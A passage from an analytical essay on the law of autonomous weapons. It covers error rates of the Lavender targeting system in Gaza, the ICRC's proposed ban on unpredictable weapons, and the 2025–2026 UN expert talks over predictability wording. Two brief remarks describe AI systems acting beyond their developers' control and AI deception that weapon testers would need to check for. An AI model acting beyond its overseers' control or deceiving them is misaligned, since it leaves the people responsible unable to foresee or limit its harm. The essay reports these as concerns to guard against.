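If families then flee their homes and 30% of the phones change hands, the error rate doubles to 20%, even though the software is unchanged. In the earlier notation, $C$ has changed. A sample check from the second week of a war is therefore weak evidence of the error rate in the eighth. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, found no indication that the army corrected the model while it was in use.

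A 20-second review would not have caught these mistakes. A phone that passes from one brother to another still belongs to a man.

### Deaths that the error rate doesn't count

Even an exact error rate would measure only how often Lavender picks the wrong person. Suppose each strike kills the target and four civilians who live with him, and 10% of the targets are themselves civilians. A hundred strikes would then kill 410 civilians, and the error rate would account for only the 10 who were mistaken for fighters.

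The target also has to be at home, and Abraham and Szor write that in many cases he was not. If the identification is right 90% of the time and a tracking program is right 80% of the time about where he is, a strike that kills his family has only a 72% chance of killing a fighter.

Whether an attack on a house is lawful therefore depends heavily on proportionality. The two sides disagree on how the army assessed it, and a more accurate Lavender would not settle that disagreement. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the film claims that officers could get approval to target junior operatives when up to 20 civilian casualties were expected. The military replies that the film mistook the casualty levels at which a more senior commander must approve a strike for permission to kill that many people. It says the real levels were much lower than the film's highest figure but has not published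 them.

### Tested performance and human error

Armies have always used weapons that sometimes miss, and someone who relies on outcome prediction can treat Lavender's 90% accuracy like the figures in an artillery table, as measured performance that a commander takes into account.

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, argues that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who are often frightened, biased and exhausted. He objects that critics instead compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as he intended. The same argument can be made for targeting software. If unaided analysts would wrongly identify 15% of their targets and the software only 10%, an army that relies on unaided analysts will attack 50 more misidentified people for every 1,000 targets. On this view, the duty to take feasible precautions might favour the software.

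This is a good argument against rejecting software just because it makes mistakes. It is harder to apply to Lavender, because no published figure shows how often Israeli analysts were wrong without it. The argument is also about error rates per strike, and software may change the number of strikes. Ben Daniel's opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That total covers all targets, not only the people Lavender marked. If analysts alone could prepare 1,000 strikes with a 15% error rate, and the software makes 10,000 possible with a 10% error rate, the number of wrong strikes rises from 150 to 1,000.

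A defender of the software can correctly answer that the other 9,000 strikes hit fighters and that the law sets no limit on the number of lawful attacks. But the defender must then give up the claim that a lower error rate will spare civilians, which was the main appeal of the comparison.

Misidentifying a target also differs from missing it. A crew whose bomb misses by 50 metres was still aiming at something it was allowed to attack, but a crew given a wrong identification aims at a civilian, and an accurate bomb makes that civilian's death more likely. The law can excuse a reasonable mistake of this kind, but only if those who planned the attack did everything feasible to verify the target. An officer who knows the error rate is 10% has a reason to check further, and can't use that rate as an excuse if further checks were possible.

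Kwik and Van Engers take a position between the two sides, accepting imperfect weapons but wanting commanders to understand them. In an article that followed *Algorithmic fog of war*, they argue that the law demands both good performance and explainability, although improving one can reduce the other. The 90% figure for Lavender would be evidence of performance, but it would not help an officer notice that a particular name was on the list because of a second-hand phone. This is one reason the ICRC wants users to be able to explain a system's results.

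### Doubt about a particular person

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" if there is doubt about whether they are one. Israel has not joined the Protocol, and it is less settled how far the same presumption binds every state as customary law. States also disagree about how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply. Britain declared on ratifying the Protocol that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The judges at Galić's trial wrote that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that he is a combatant.

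None of these versions of the rule contains a percentage. A soldier who is 90% sure that the man in front of him is a fighter might well hold a reasonable belief, so the rule doesn't automatically exclude a system with a 10% error rate. But the rule applies to each person on the list, and the system's 90% accuracy is only an average across all of them.

Suppose a list of 1,000 names contains 100 errors. Of the people on it, 800 have very high scores, and 2% of them, or 16, are civilians. The other 200 are just above the threshold, and 42% of them, or 84, are civilians. An officer who has heard only that the list is 90% accurate will treat everyone on it as almost certainly a fighter, though for those 200 the chance is only 58%. If the officer treats those 200 as civilians, the error rate among the remaining targets falls to 2%, and the army forgoes attacks on 116 fighters. The rule on doubt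 exists to make armies accept that loss, even when they want as many targets as possible.

Defenders of tested performance can reply that all evidence is probabilistic. Informants lie, cameras blur, and an analyst's judgment has an error rate too, even if nobody has measured it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a human decision by itself removes doubt. Judging each attack separately is valuable because it adds information about the person targeted that an average error rate leaves out, such as who has been using the phone. A system could supply some of that information itself if its scores were reliable probabilities, so that four out of five people who scored 80 were fighters. Nobody has published evidence that Lavender's scores worked that way, or that the reviewers looked at them.

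Under Article 50(1), a person still counts as a civilian if analysts have no time to resolve a real doubt about them. The duty to verify covers only what is feasible, and an army may object that thorough checks are impossible at this scale, since 37,000 names at two hours each would take 74,000 hours. But Article 50(1) has no such limit.

The Israeli military accepts much of this in its written rules, which forbid relying on such tools alone "regardless of how accurate they are". It therefore denies, rather than defends, the practice that the officers Abraham interviewed describe, in which a good result on a sample was used to justify adopting the whole list.

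If the practice did exist, the decision to adopt the list is harder to defend than many of the strikes that followed. An officer who approved one name faced a 10% risk of a mistake, but whoever authorised the use of the whole list could foresee that thousands of the people on it were civilians. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using software in this way leads to systematic violations of the law. Ben Daniel objects that the law examines attacks one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the overall result when an army produces thousands of targets. But the duty to verify targets also binds whoever plans an attack, and a commander who lets officers skip verification for thousands of targets is planning all of those attacks.

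## The Red Cross proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

The ICRC has proposed a ban that depends on what people can foresee. It began urging states to agree on limits for autonomous weapons in 2015, but for years it didn't say whether the limits should be law or policy. In May 2021 it called for new binding rules (ICRC, 2021). It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, banning unpredictable ones, and restricting the rest by target, area, duration and supervision. The ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover Lavender, because the ICRC's papers leave out software that only advises people.

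It counted a weapon as unpredictable if its design or use means that its "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

### Which words concern the effects

All three verbs apply to "effects", so "predicted" means predicting outcomes. Because the definition covers use as well as design, the ban could apply to a weapon in a town but not to the same weapon on the high seas. The definition doesn't say how much confidence "sufficiently" requires. The ICRC objects that the user of an unpredictable weapon can't know whether it will strike civilians or combatants, or whether its effects will stay within legal limits. Presumably, then, the user must know enough to judge both.

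The other two verbs, "understood" and "explained", are harder to apply to effects alone. A gunner can use tables to predict what a shell will do without knowing any chemistry. But explaining why an autonomous weapon struck a bus requires knowing how it picked its target.

The ICRC cannot mean for the ban to require users to predict what a weapon will do. According to its background paper, the effects of every autonomous weapon are inherently somewhat unpredictable, because the user doesn't know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. If that were enough for a ban, all autonomous weapons would be banned and none would be left to restrict.

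The background paper then describes a further unpredictability "at the design level" that comes from machine learning, which makes the process inside the weapon extremely hard to understand, predict and explain wherever the weapon is used. This concerns the weapon's workings rather than its effects. The ICRC connects the two by arguing that people who can't reasonably anticipate what would trigger a strike can't limit its effects either. It adds that if the weapon's functioning is opaque, neither the legal reviewer nor the commander can determine whether the weapon is lawful.

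Requiring users to anticipate what would trigger a strike falls somewhere between requiring them to predict a weapon's actions and requiring them to predict the outcomes. The user must know which situations would lead to a strike, but need not know which of them will arise. A Harpy's user and a soldier laying a mine can do this, but the user of a trained network can do it only by testing. A mine's effects can still be unlawful even if the soldier knows what triggers it. The ICRC addresses weapons that any passer-by can set off through its other proposed ban, on targeting people.

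### From effects to functioning and partly back

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) sets out the legal reasoning in more detail. It treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because only people can make the legal assessment and they can't make it later. The user must therefore check beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. In the earlier example of six radars, the five on empty hillsides could not make up for the one beside the clinic. The ICRC thinks such a check is possible only if strict limits reduce the number of potential outcomes. The user can then make it without knowing which strike will happen.

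The ICRC published another version in December 2025. One passage repeats the 2021 definition, but in the closing recommendations the ICRC describes unpredictable weapons as those that don't allow a user to understand, predict and explain "the system's functioning and effects". It omits "sufficiently" there, although in the next sentence it asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the effects. It names weapons that incorporate machine learning, and certain swarms, as likely examples.

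The added word would matter for a drone that recognises enemy warships with a network nobody can interpret. If a navy sends the drone into a stretch of sea it has closed to civilian shipping, and limited fuel keeps the drone inside that area, the navy can predict with high confidence that its effects will be lawful. The 2021 definition would therefore not ban the drone, but the December wording, read literally, would.

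The ICRC argues for looking at the machine on the grounds that using an opaque weapon is "tantamount to blind firing", because the user can't direct it at a specific military objective. The comparison fits when the user has no relevant evidence about what the weapon will hit, but it fits less well when the weapon has struck the right kind of target in thousands of trials under similar conditions, since a gunner firing blind has no such evidence.

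The ICRC goes further on swarms. It argues that nobody can know a complex swarm's performance except as probability distributions that depend on anticipated inputs from the environment, and it finds it hard to accept that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects. As a general argument, this would also count against artillery, because officers know where shells will land only as a probability distribution, and the tribunal in Martić's case relied on one. The argument is stronger if it focuses on the inputs. A firing table covers wind and range, which the crew can measure, whereas a swarm's behaviour may depend on encounters that nobody has anticipated.

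In August 2026 governments were about to hold their last scheduled round of expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commented on their draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026, CCW/GGE.1/2026/WP.4). It urged them to keep paragraph 32, which prohibits using these weapons where people can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as international humanitarian law requires. It also defended paragraph 39(c), which concerns the weapon itself. The ICRC considers that the two paragraphs together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

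| Text | What people must be able to do | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, May 2021 | Sufficiently understand, predict and explain the effects | Effects |
| ICRC, December 2025 | Understand, predict and explain the functioning and effects | Both |
| Draft paragraph 32, which the ICRC supports | Anticipate the effects and limit them as IHL requires | Effects |
| Draft paragraph 39(c), which the ICRC supports | Rely on a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable system | The machine |

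The draft prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects can't be foreseen, and it addresses opacity through requirements on the system. The ICRC asked for two additions, neither of which would ban a weapon for being opaque. One is the ban on targeting people, and the other would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Someone may correctly judge the bus to be a military target when activating the weapon and still hit civilians an hour later.

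It is unclear whether the ICRC regards paragraph 32 as equivalent to its own ban or as the best that governments were likely to accept. It called the draft a baseline for negotiation and referred readers to the December paper for details. In November, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states must act "to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Days later, governments agreed to spend two more years on an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Anews reported that the ICRC then repeated its call for a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. According to *Kızılhaç, ülkelere otonom silahlar için yasal bağlayıcı belge çağrısını yineledi*, a Turkish news report on the same statement, the ICRC also raised a newer concern, that AI systems increasingly show the potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or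 use them.

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, gave examples that week in an interview with the news agency AFP. According to HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, he considered the risks relatively limited when a warship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles on the high seas. He was more worried about loitering munitions that search for radars, because a radar might stand on infrastructure that civilians also use. No one approves the individual strike in either case, so the two cases differ mostly in their surroundings.

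### Reliability, behaviour and effects

The wording keeps shifting partly because "predictable" can describe several things. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, starts from the common view that an AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. It then examines what those two demands mean for a weapon, and how predictable and understandable the weapon should be in a given use. Its recommendations include a shared vocabulary and standard measures for grading systems.

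People who call a weapon predictable may mean its reliability, its behaviour or its effects. Suppose a robot boat finds and blows up sea mines in a closed bay. It is reliable if it finds 98% of the mines both in trials and in the bay. Its behaviour is unpredictable in that its crew can't say where it will turn next, because that depends on the echoes it picks up. But the crew can predict its effects well enough to know that it will hurt nobody, because there are no other boats in the bay. If the authorities reopen the bay to fishing boats, the robot may be just as reliable and behave the same way, but the crew can no longer be sure that it will hurt nobody.

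### Understanding as evidence

An advocate of outcome prediction can accept that effects are what matter under the law and still want to know how the machine works. In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre on the law of war, retired Royal Air Force lawyer William Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when a system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. The same faulty reasoning could later produce a disastrous answer.

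Suppose a network recognises tanks without an error in 3,000 trials. By the 3/n rule, its error rate is probably below 0.1%. But every tank in the trials stood in churned mud, and every civilian vehicle was on a road. The network may have learned to respond to turrets, or it may have learned to respond to mud. Let $M$ be the possibility that it learned mud, and suppose reviewers thought beforehand that this had a 10% chance. Both kinds of network would pass all the trials, so the results can't help to tell them apart:

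$$P(M \mid \text{3,000 clean trials}) = P(M) = 10\%.$$

Now the army takes the weapon to farmland after heavy rain. Suppose a network that responds to mud attacks half the tractors it meets, and one that responds to turrets attacks one in a thousand. The chance that the weapon attacks a given tractor is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 5\%,$$

about fifty times the bound from the trials.

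Suppose next that engineers have a tool which shows what part of an image the network responds to, and that the tool is right 95% of the time. It points to the turret. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(M \mid \text{tool points to turret}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.6\%,$$

and the chance of attacking a tractor falls to about 0.4%. The weapon and its test record are the same as before. Only the reviewers' grounds for applying the record to farmland have improved.

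Better tests could also have found this flaw. If the network responds to mud, it has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of making no errors in ten trials with muddy tractors. In this example, an explanation mainly helps testers choose which trials to stage, and a tester who happens to think of mud doesn't need it. Without an explanation, though, testers have no way to know when they have thought of every feature that might matter.

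If understanding matters only as evidence, the amount required should depend on how much the battlefield differs from the trials and how much harm an error could do. Very little would be enough for the drone in the closed sea. A weapon for use in a town would require much more, perhaps more than anyone can currently achieve for a large network. Understanding would also not be sufficient on its own. Patriot's engineers could read every criterion in its software, but nobody seems to have checked those criteria against the Tornado's route.

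### A duty to explain each strike

The ICRC also argues that courts will find it hard to hold anyone to account for a violation if the people responsible can't say why a weapon struck a particular person or object. On this view, a forecast can't replace an explanation, however small its $\varepsilon$, because a family whose house the weapon destroyed deserves to know why it hit their house.

The obvious objection is that commanders can't explain the decisions of soldiers or animals in this sense either. A handler relies on a dog to clear a road without knowing what the dog smelled. An officer can't trace what happens in a private's brain before the private fires. The officer relies on the private's training, past conduct and behavior under stress, which is much the same kind of evidence as a test record.

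Boothby accepts that people make mistakes and will probably make more as war gets faster. But he argues that people can identify and understand a human error, learn from it and even forgive it, whereas they may not find out in time, or at all, what went wrong in an AI process. This difference is real, but it is only partly about explanation. The private can answer questions, and a court can punish him. His account of why he fired may still be mistaken or self-serving, and investigators can't examine his thoughts to check it. Engineers can at least run the software again on the same recorded data. The dog can't answer questions either, but it finds explosives and doesn't attack anyone, so a handler who doubts it can usually check before any harm is done.

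The ICRC rejects the comparison between machines and soldiers. It instead compares a person using an ordinary weapon against a target she chose with a person using an autonomous weapon against a target she didn't choose. That seems the right comparison for a commander choosing between weapons. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons always make it harder to foresee and limit the effects of an attack, and that they reduce precision because the user knows less about the eventual target. But a user who knows the target can still miss it. The crews who fired on Zagreb had chosen their targets, and their rockets landed up to a kilometre from where they were aimed. A weapon that homes in on a radar signal might have done less harm, depending on where the radar was.

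The comparison does help to show that the person's decision must be explicable, since the ICRC insists that a person always decides to carry out the attack. She can say that scouts had reported radars in the valley and no civilians, that the weapon responds only to certain frequencies, and that it could stay in the air for two hours. This explains the attack without accounting for each calculation in the software.

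If the weapon then hits a weather station, investigators will want to know whether she was careless or the software was faulty. They could learn much of this from a log of the sensor readings, the software version and the limits she set. With a trained network, the log would show that the weapon gave the station a high score as a radar, but it might not show why, and investigators might be unable to tell whether the designers should have foreseen the mistake. The duty to explain is therefore a better argument for requiring records than for banning every system whose scores nobody can interpret.

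### Whether an unexplained result can be discriminating

In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby asks whether a process can count as discriminating under Article 51(4) if nobody can explain its outcome. For proportionality, he restates the question as whether people can predict the outcome and determine "with acceptable reliability" that it complies with the law. Answering that question requires evidence about results, and an explanation is one way to provide it.

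He gives a qualified answer. If explanation were strictly required, weapons that use unexplained processes to find and engage targets would be unlawful. He notes that some such capabilities already exist, and expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage. He thinks governments will treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set the level needed for each use in national policy. On a scale of zero to ten, a system that helps decide whether to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten, and any system involved in using force would need a high score.

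Boothby's approach relies mostly on the legal review. A commander may assume that a weapon her government has issued is lawful if she keeps to its conditions of use, so she need not be able to explain the network. The ICRC wants both the reviewer and the user to be able to understand the weapon. Boothby's approach is more realistic in the field, but it works only if the stated conditions cover the situations the commander meets. When they don't, only she is in a position to notice, so she needs to know something about what the weapon responds to.

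The tests he describes would also be very hard to carry out. Testers must have "a complete list" of whatever could make a system perform wrongly, from hacking to deception by the AI, and test for all of it. Nobody could draw up such a list for a large trained network. He also wants testers to assess whether the system reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. KataGo's confidence in winning stayed above 99% until just before it lost, so a system's own estimate of how well it is doing may not be a reliable warning.

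He also raises a difficulty with systems made of many linked AI programs. Even if engineers could explain each program, they might not be able to explain what the programs do together, and the same doubts would then apply to the whole system.

### Doubts about "predictability" as a standard

Kate Conroy, who works on the ethics of military AI, told a Red Cross conference in October 2024 that "predictability" is open to interpretation, and that what counts as predictable enough is probably subjective and depends on an organisation's military objectives (Conroy 2024, *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*). She added that focusing on predictability "is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes", because people had meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars, and the AI did as instructed.

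Conroy isn't opposed to rules. She thinks autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. She thinks the easiest improvement would be stronger legal reviews, and a harder one would be investing heavily in keeping military decision-makers informed about the civilians around a target.

Conroy is right that a commander who accepts unlawful deaths will find a predictable weapon more useful than an unpredictable one, and that the ICRC's ban would not stop such a commander. But other rules already prohibit that conduct, and few people expect a ban on one kind of weapon to prevent every kind of crime. Her remarks are better as an argument about priorities. However, she gave no figures for how much harm comes from planned attacks and how much from weapons that surprise their users, and fully autonomous weapons are still too rare in populated areas for past harm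 to be a good guide.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that predictability is a spectrum, so dividing weapons into predictable and unpredictable ones isn't straightforward. They would weigh predictability together with other factors, using a method adapted from climate risk assessment. The method considers the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what measures exist to reduce the harm. A very unpredictable weapon with a negligible impact might then be acceptable.

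The example is a convincing objection to judging weapons by their behaviour, but the ICRC's 2021 definition, which Blanchard and colleagues quote, concerns effects. Suppose one weapon does something unexpected on a fifth of its flights over empty ocean, and one in every thousand of those surprises kills one person. A second weapon does something unexpected on only 1% of its flights, but it flies over a city and each surprise kills ten people. The first causes 0.0002 deaths per flight on average and the second 0.1, which is 500 times as many. Under the ICRC's definition, the ocean weapon could well count as predictable.

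Effects also lie on a spectrum, but the law often draws lines across one. Courts and commanders have to decide whether civilian harm is "excessive" even though nobody has put a number on the word, and the ICRC's "reasonable degree of certainty" is no vaguer. The lack of a number is a bigger problem before a weapon is in use, when a manufacturer or reviewer needs to know what evidence will be enough and has no attack to judge it by.

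A risk assessment leaves the same gap, because someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum with many kinds of participants to decide this, but concede that it is hard to say who belongs to the global community whose tolerance should count. Until such a forum exists, the armies that want the weapons would presumably decide, and the people living where those armies use them would bear most of the risk.

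## The United Nations text on autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

The governments that would have to accept the ICRC's proposed ban have been drafting their own rules in Geneva, through a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties. The Group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence that all the others accept. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts.

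In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that depended on whether people could anticipate and control a weapon's effects. The Group's report that year asked states to limit, where necessary, the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operation. Neither document required anyone to foresee which target the weapon would select.

Later that year the parties gave the Group the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are building blocks for a later agreement. An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that didn't could both accept this wording.

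### The clause on effects

The Group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a draft known as the rolling text and revised it as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) prohibits using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use.

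This clause is about outcomes. In the notation used earlier, the circumstances of use are $C$, and the reference to IHL supplies the lawful bounds $L$. The clause sets no value for $\varepsilon$, the acceptable chance of an unlawful result, so that question is left to existing law.

The phrase "anticipated and limited" leaves some doubt about whether the ban applies when either one is impossible or only when both are. The natural reading is that users must be able to do both, which also fits Article 51(4), under which an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker can't limit its effects. A ban that required both to be impossible would have allowed the Orkan rocket attack on Zagreb, because anyone with the firing tables could have anticipated how widely the rockets would scatter, though nobody could have limited them to a lawful target.

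On this reading, "anticipated" can't mean knowing where each strike will fall, because the clause would then ban a drone that hunts warships in a closed and empty stretch of sea. The words "as required by IHL" count against such a strict meaning.

The December text also contains measures to keep these weapons under human judgement and control. The table sorts the main provisions by the kind of prediction each involves.

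| Provision, December 2025 | Actions or outcomes |
|---|---|
| Nobody may use the weapon if its effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited | Outcomes |
| Users should be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Outcomes |
| The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention | Actions, but only by type |
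| People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should disable or destroy itself | Neither; it limits the damage when a prediction fails |
| The weapon should operate inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects | Outcomes |
| Testing and training should let people understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects | Both |

The limit on engagements matters because small risks add up over many attacks and learned software may repeat the same mistake. With a limit of five, a faulty weapon can make at most five mistakes before a person has to decide whether to send it out again.

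The provision on mission parameters covers changes made through "real-time machine learning", but it may not cover the most likely kind, a change in what the weapon recognises as a target. Suppose a commander tells a weapon to attack tanks inside a ten-kilometre circle for two hours. The weapon keeps learning in flight and begins to classify armoured bulldozers as tanks. The target type, area and time limit are still the ones the commander set, so the weapon has arguably not changed its mission parameters, but it will now attack vehicles she did not intend it to attack.

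Under a more relevant provision of the December text, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. It is unclear whether a network's own learning counts as a modification.

### Which weapons the text covers

Under the December text, a weapon is a lethal autonomous weapon system if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator has set the target's parameters.

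The definition changed during 2026. On 4 September, hours before the Group adopted its report, the chair explained how to read the new version. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. He said a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they have chosen only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the definition covers the system.

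A Harpy sent to attack any radar in a valley would therefore be a lethal autonomous weapon system. A missile fired at a column of tanks that scouts have found might not be one, even if it selects which tank to hit by itself.

The weapons that the text regulates are mostly ones whose users don't know which object they will hit. The Group drafted limits for these weapons and reserved its prohibitions for particular cases, which would make little sense if most governments thought the law already required users to foresee each target. This is evidence only of what the negotiators assumed, because they did not settle what "a specific military objective" means in Article 51(4), and several insisted that the text would not change anyone's legal position.

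### Four words about the machine

The December text did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". By August 2026 the draft contained all four, in the sub-paragraph on the weapon itself. The ICRC defended that sub-paragraph, and delegations argued over it on 2 and 3 September. The United Nations publishes automatic transcripts of the formal sessions, but they are not official records.

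Some delegations objected that the terms did not set a clear standard. In the United Nations (2026) transcript for 3 September, Israel said it was unclear how the terms related to compliance with IHL, and singled out "traceable". The day before, Singapore had noted that several delegations were still asking how much predictability the text required. Singapore, France and Australia asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently" to be added before the terms.

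Türkiye's delegate objected that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". She said the draft, read literally, could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including a human operator. She asked only for a qualifier such as "reasonably", not for the word to be removed.

Pakistan answered that nobody was seeking absolute predictability. It thought people could anticipate a system's behaviour and effects only if the system was predictable. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with IHL without being able to predict a system's effects, for instance when assessing collateral damage. Ukraine, which is at war and has a strong interest in such weapons, said the requirement reflected "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable system.

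The speakers did not all use "predictability" in the same way. Nottingham University proposed defining it as reliably anticipating a weapon's "outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. Utrecht University, which also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, equated it with being able to anticipate the weapon's effects. On that view, the clause on effects and the rules on precautions and proportionality already required predictability (United Nations, 2026, transcript for 2 September).

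Türkiye's objection is strong against the Nottingham definition, because nobody can list in advance everything a trained network will output. It is much weaker against the Utrecht definition, because the drone in the closed stretch of sea would meet it.

The Swiss argument supports a rule on effects but doesn't show that a separate rule on the machine is necessary. Pakistan argues that it is, treating knowledge of the machine's behaviour as the way to foresee its effects. That is often true, but the drone's effects are easier to foresee than its behaviour.

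Australia proposed a middle position, that systems be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that their functioning and effects comply with IHL. How predictable and explainable a system had to be would depend on its use. This proposal comes close to treating an understanding of the machine as evidence about its effects, and it would have addressed most of Türkiye's complaint.

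The argument over "traceable" was partly a misunderstanding. Pakistan could not see how anyone could ensure accountability without the word. Britain said engineers generally use "traceability" to mean reconstructing the data and decision logic behind a system's outputs, not tracing a weapon back to the person responsible. It suggested keeping only "explainability", which it considered closely related.

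Utrecht University thought traceability was the only one of the four ideas in the disputed sub-paragraph that the rest of the draft hardly covered. It suggested adding a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. It argued that this would preserve the substance of the sub-paragraph even if delegations could not agree on the sub-paragraph itself.

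### The drafts of the final week

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a new draft without the word "explainable". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed IHL language, and said he had added a clarification of what they meant in this context. Chile, Peru, Pakistan and Austria regretted the loss of "explainable" but were willing to keep working with the other three words.

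In the same draft, the chair dropped a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had, so he left the matter to future negotiations.

Early reactions to the draft were more favorable than the later arguments suggest. Brazil called it a "landing zone" and warned that any wholesale deletion or further dilution would be untenable. Austria considered it a minimum basis for moving forward. Russia welcomed "another step in the right direction". The United States thought the draft handled the balance between prohibitions and regulation well and was a sound basis for further work, but wanted to check that it stated existing law accurately.

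That afternoon the United States asked to delete what remained of the sub-paragraph on the machine, and Israel supported the request. The American delegate said his government was willing to work with the concepts but that they would need "quite a bit more work". He also wanted to add that the purpose of the measures on testing, bias and understanding was to promote compliance with IHL. Several delegations that opposed the deletion were open to this addition.

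The Pentagon's directive already sets similar standards, requiring weapons to function as anticipated and the people involved to understand the technology. The United States therefore seems to object to accepting undefined technical terms in an international text.

Different states opposed the clause on effects, which was by then paragraph 32. Russia wanted to add a passage the Group had agreed in 2019, listing risks that states must consider during design, testing and deployment, such as civilian casualties, unintended engagements and loss of control. The United States said it had "technical concerns" about paragraph 32 and the next paragraph, which banned attacks on civilians. It did not explain these concerns, but it argued that both paragraphs overlapped with neighbouring ones.

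The overlap is only partial. Paragraph 31 covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. It did not cover a weapon that is safe at sea but uncontrollable in a harbour. The clause on effects prohibits using that weapon in the harbour. A general duty to follow IHL would also prohibit this, but would not specify what a commander must be able to foresee.

Russia also wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" in paragraph 31 with "must not be used", and proposed similar changes to the next two paragraphs, calling this a matter of style. Norway agreed that the two versions meant more or less the same but wanted a clear prohibition because many governments favour a two-tier instrument, which bans some weapons and regulates the rest. Switzerland, Austria, Cuba, Panama and Peru supported the existing wording. The chair put all three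 paragraphs aside for further discussion.

### What the adopted report kept

The Group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, called the result "significantly watered down" and noted that it no longer referred to design and development, to ethical considerations, to international law beyond IHL, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

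The record supports this account, with one qualification. The December text referred to ethical considerations, design and development, and "international law, in particular IHL", but it did not contain the four words about the machine. Delegations added those words in 2026 and removed them the same year.

| Version | Clause on effects | Words about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Present | None of the four |
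| Draft that the ICRC reviewed, August 2026 | Present | Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable |
| 3 September 2026 | Present; Russia and the United States want changes | Reliable, predictable, traceable |
| Adopted 5 September 2026 | Not among the losses that Human Rights Watch lists | None, according to Human Rights Watch |

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the report. The transcripts point to the United States and Israel on the four words. Russia's recorded comment on that paragraph was about the sentence on testing, but delegations also bargained in informal meetings that have no transcript.

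The evidence that the clause on effects survived is good but indirect. Human Rights Watch complained that a reference to ethics had been removed, so it would very probably have complained if one of the main prohibitions had been removed. The best reason for doubt is a statement that Türkiye read out on 4 September, shortly before the adoption. Türkiye cited legal reviews as paragraph 37, although they had been in paragraph 38 the day before, so one of the earlier paragraphs had been deleted or merged with another. The two that the United States had called redundant are obvious candidates. Türkiye also described paragraphs 31 and 32 as using "must", which suggests that the text had kept Russia's wording, "must not be used".

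The clause on effects has therefore probably survived in some form, possibly combined with a neighbouring prohibition. If so, the negotiators dropped the requirement that came closest to predicting the weapon's actions and kept the one about outcomes. They did this because the United States objected to unclear terms and the others gave way to get a report, not because they had compared the two requirements and preferred outcomes.

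### The November mandate

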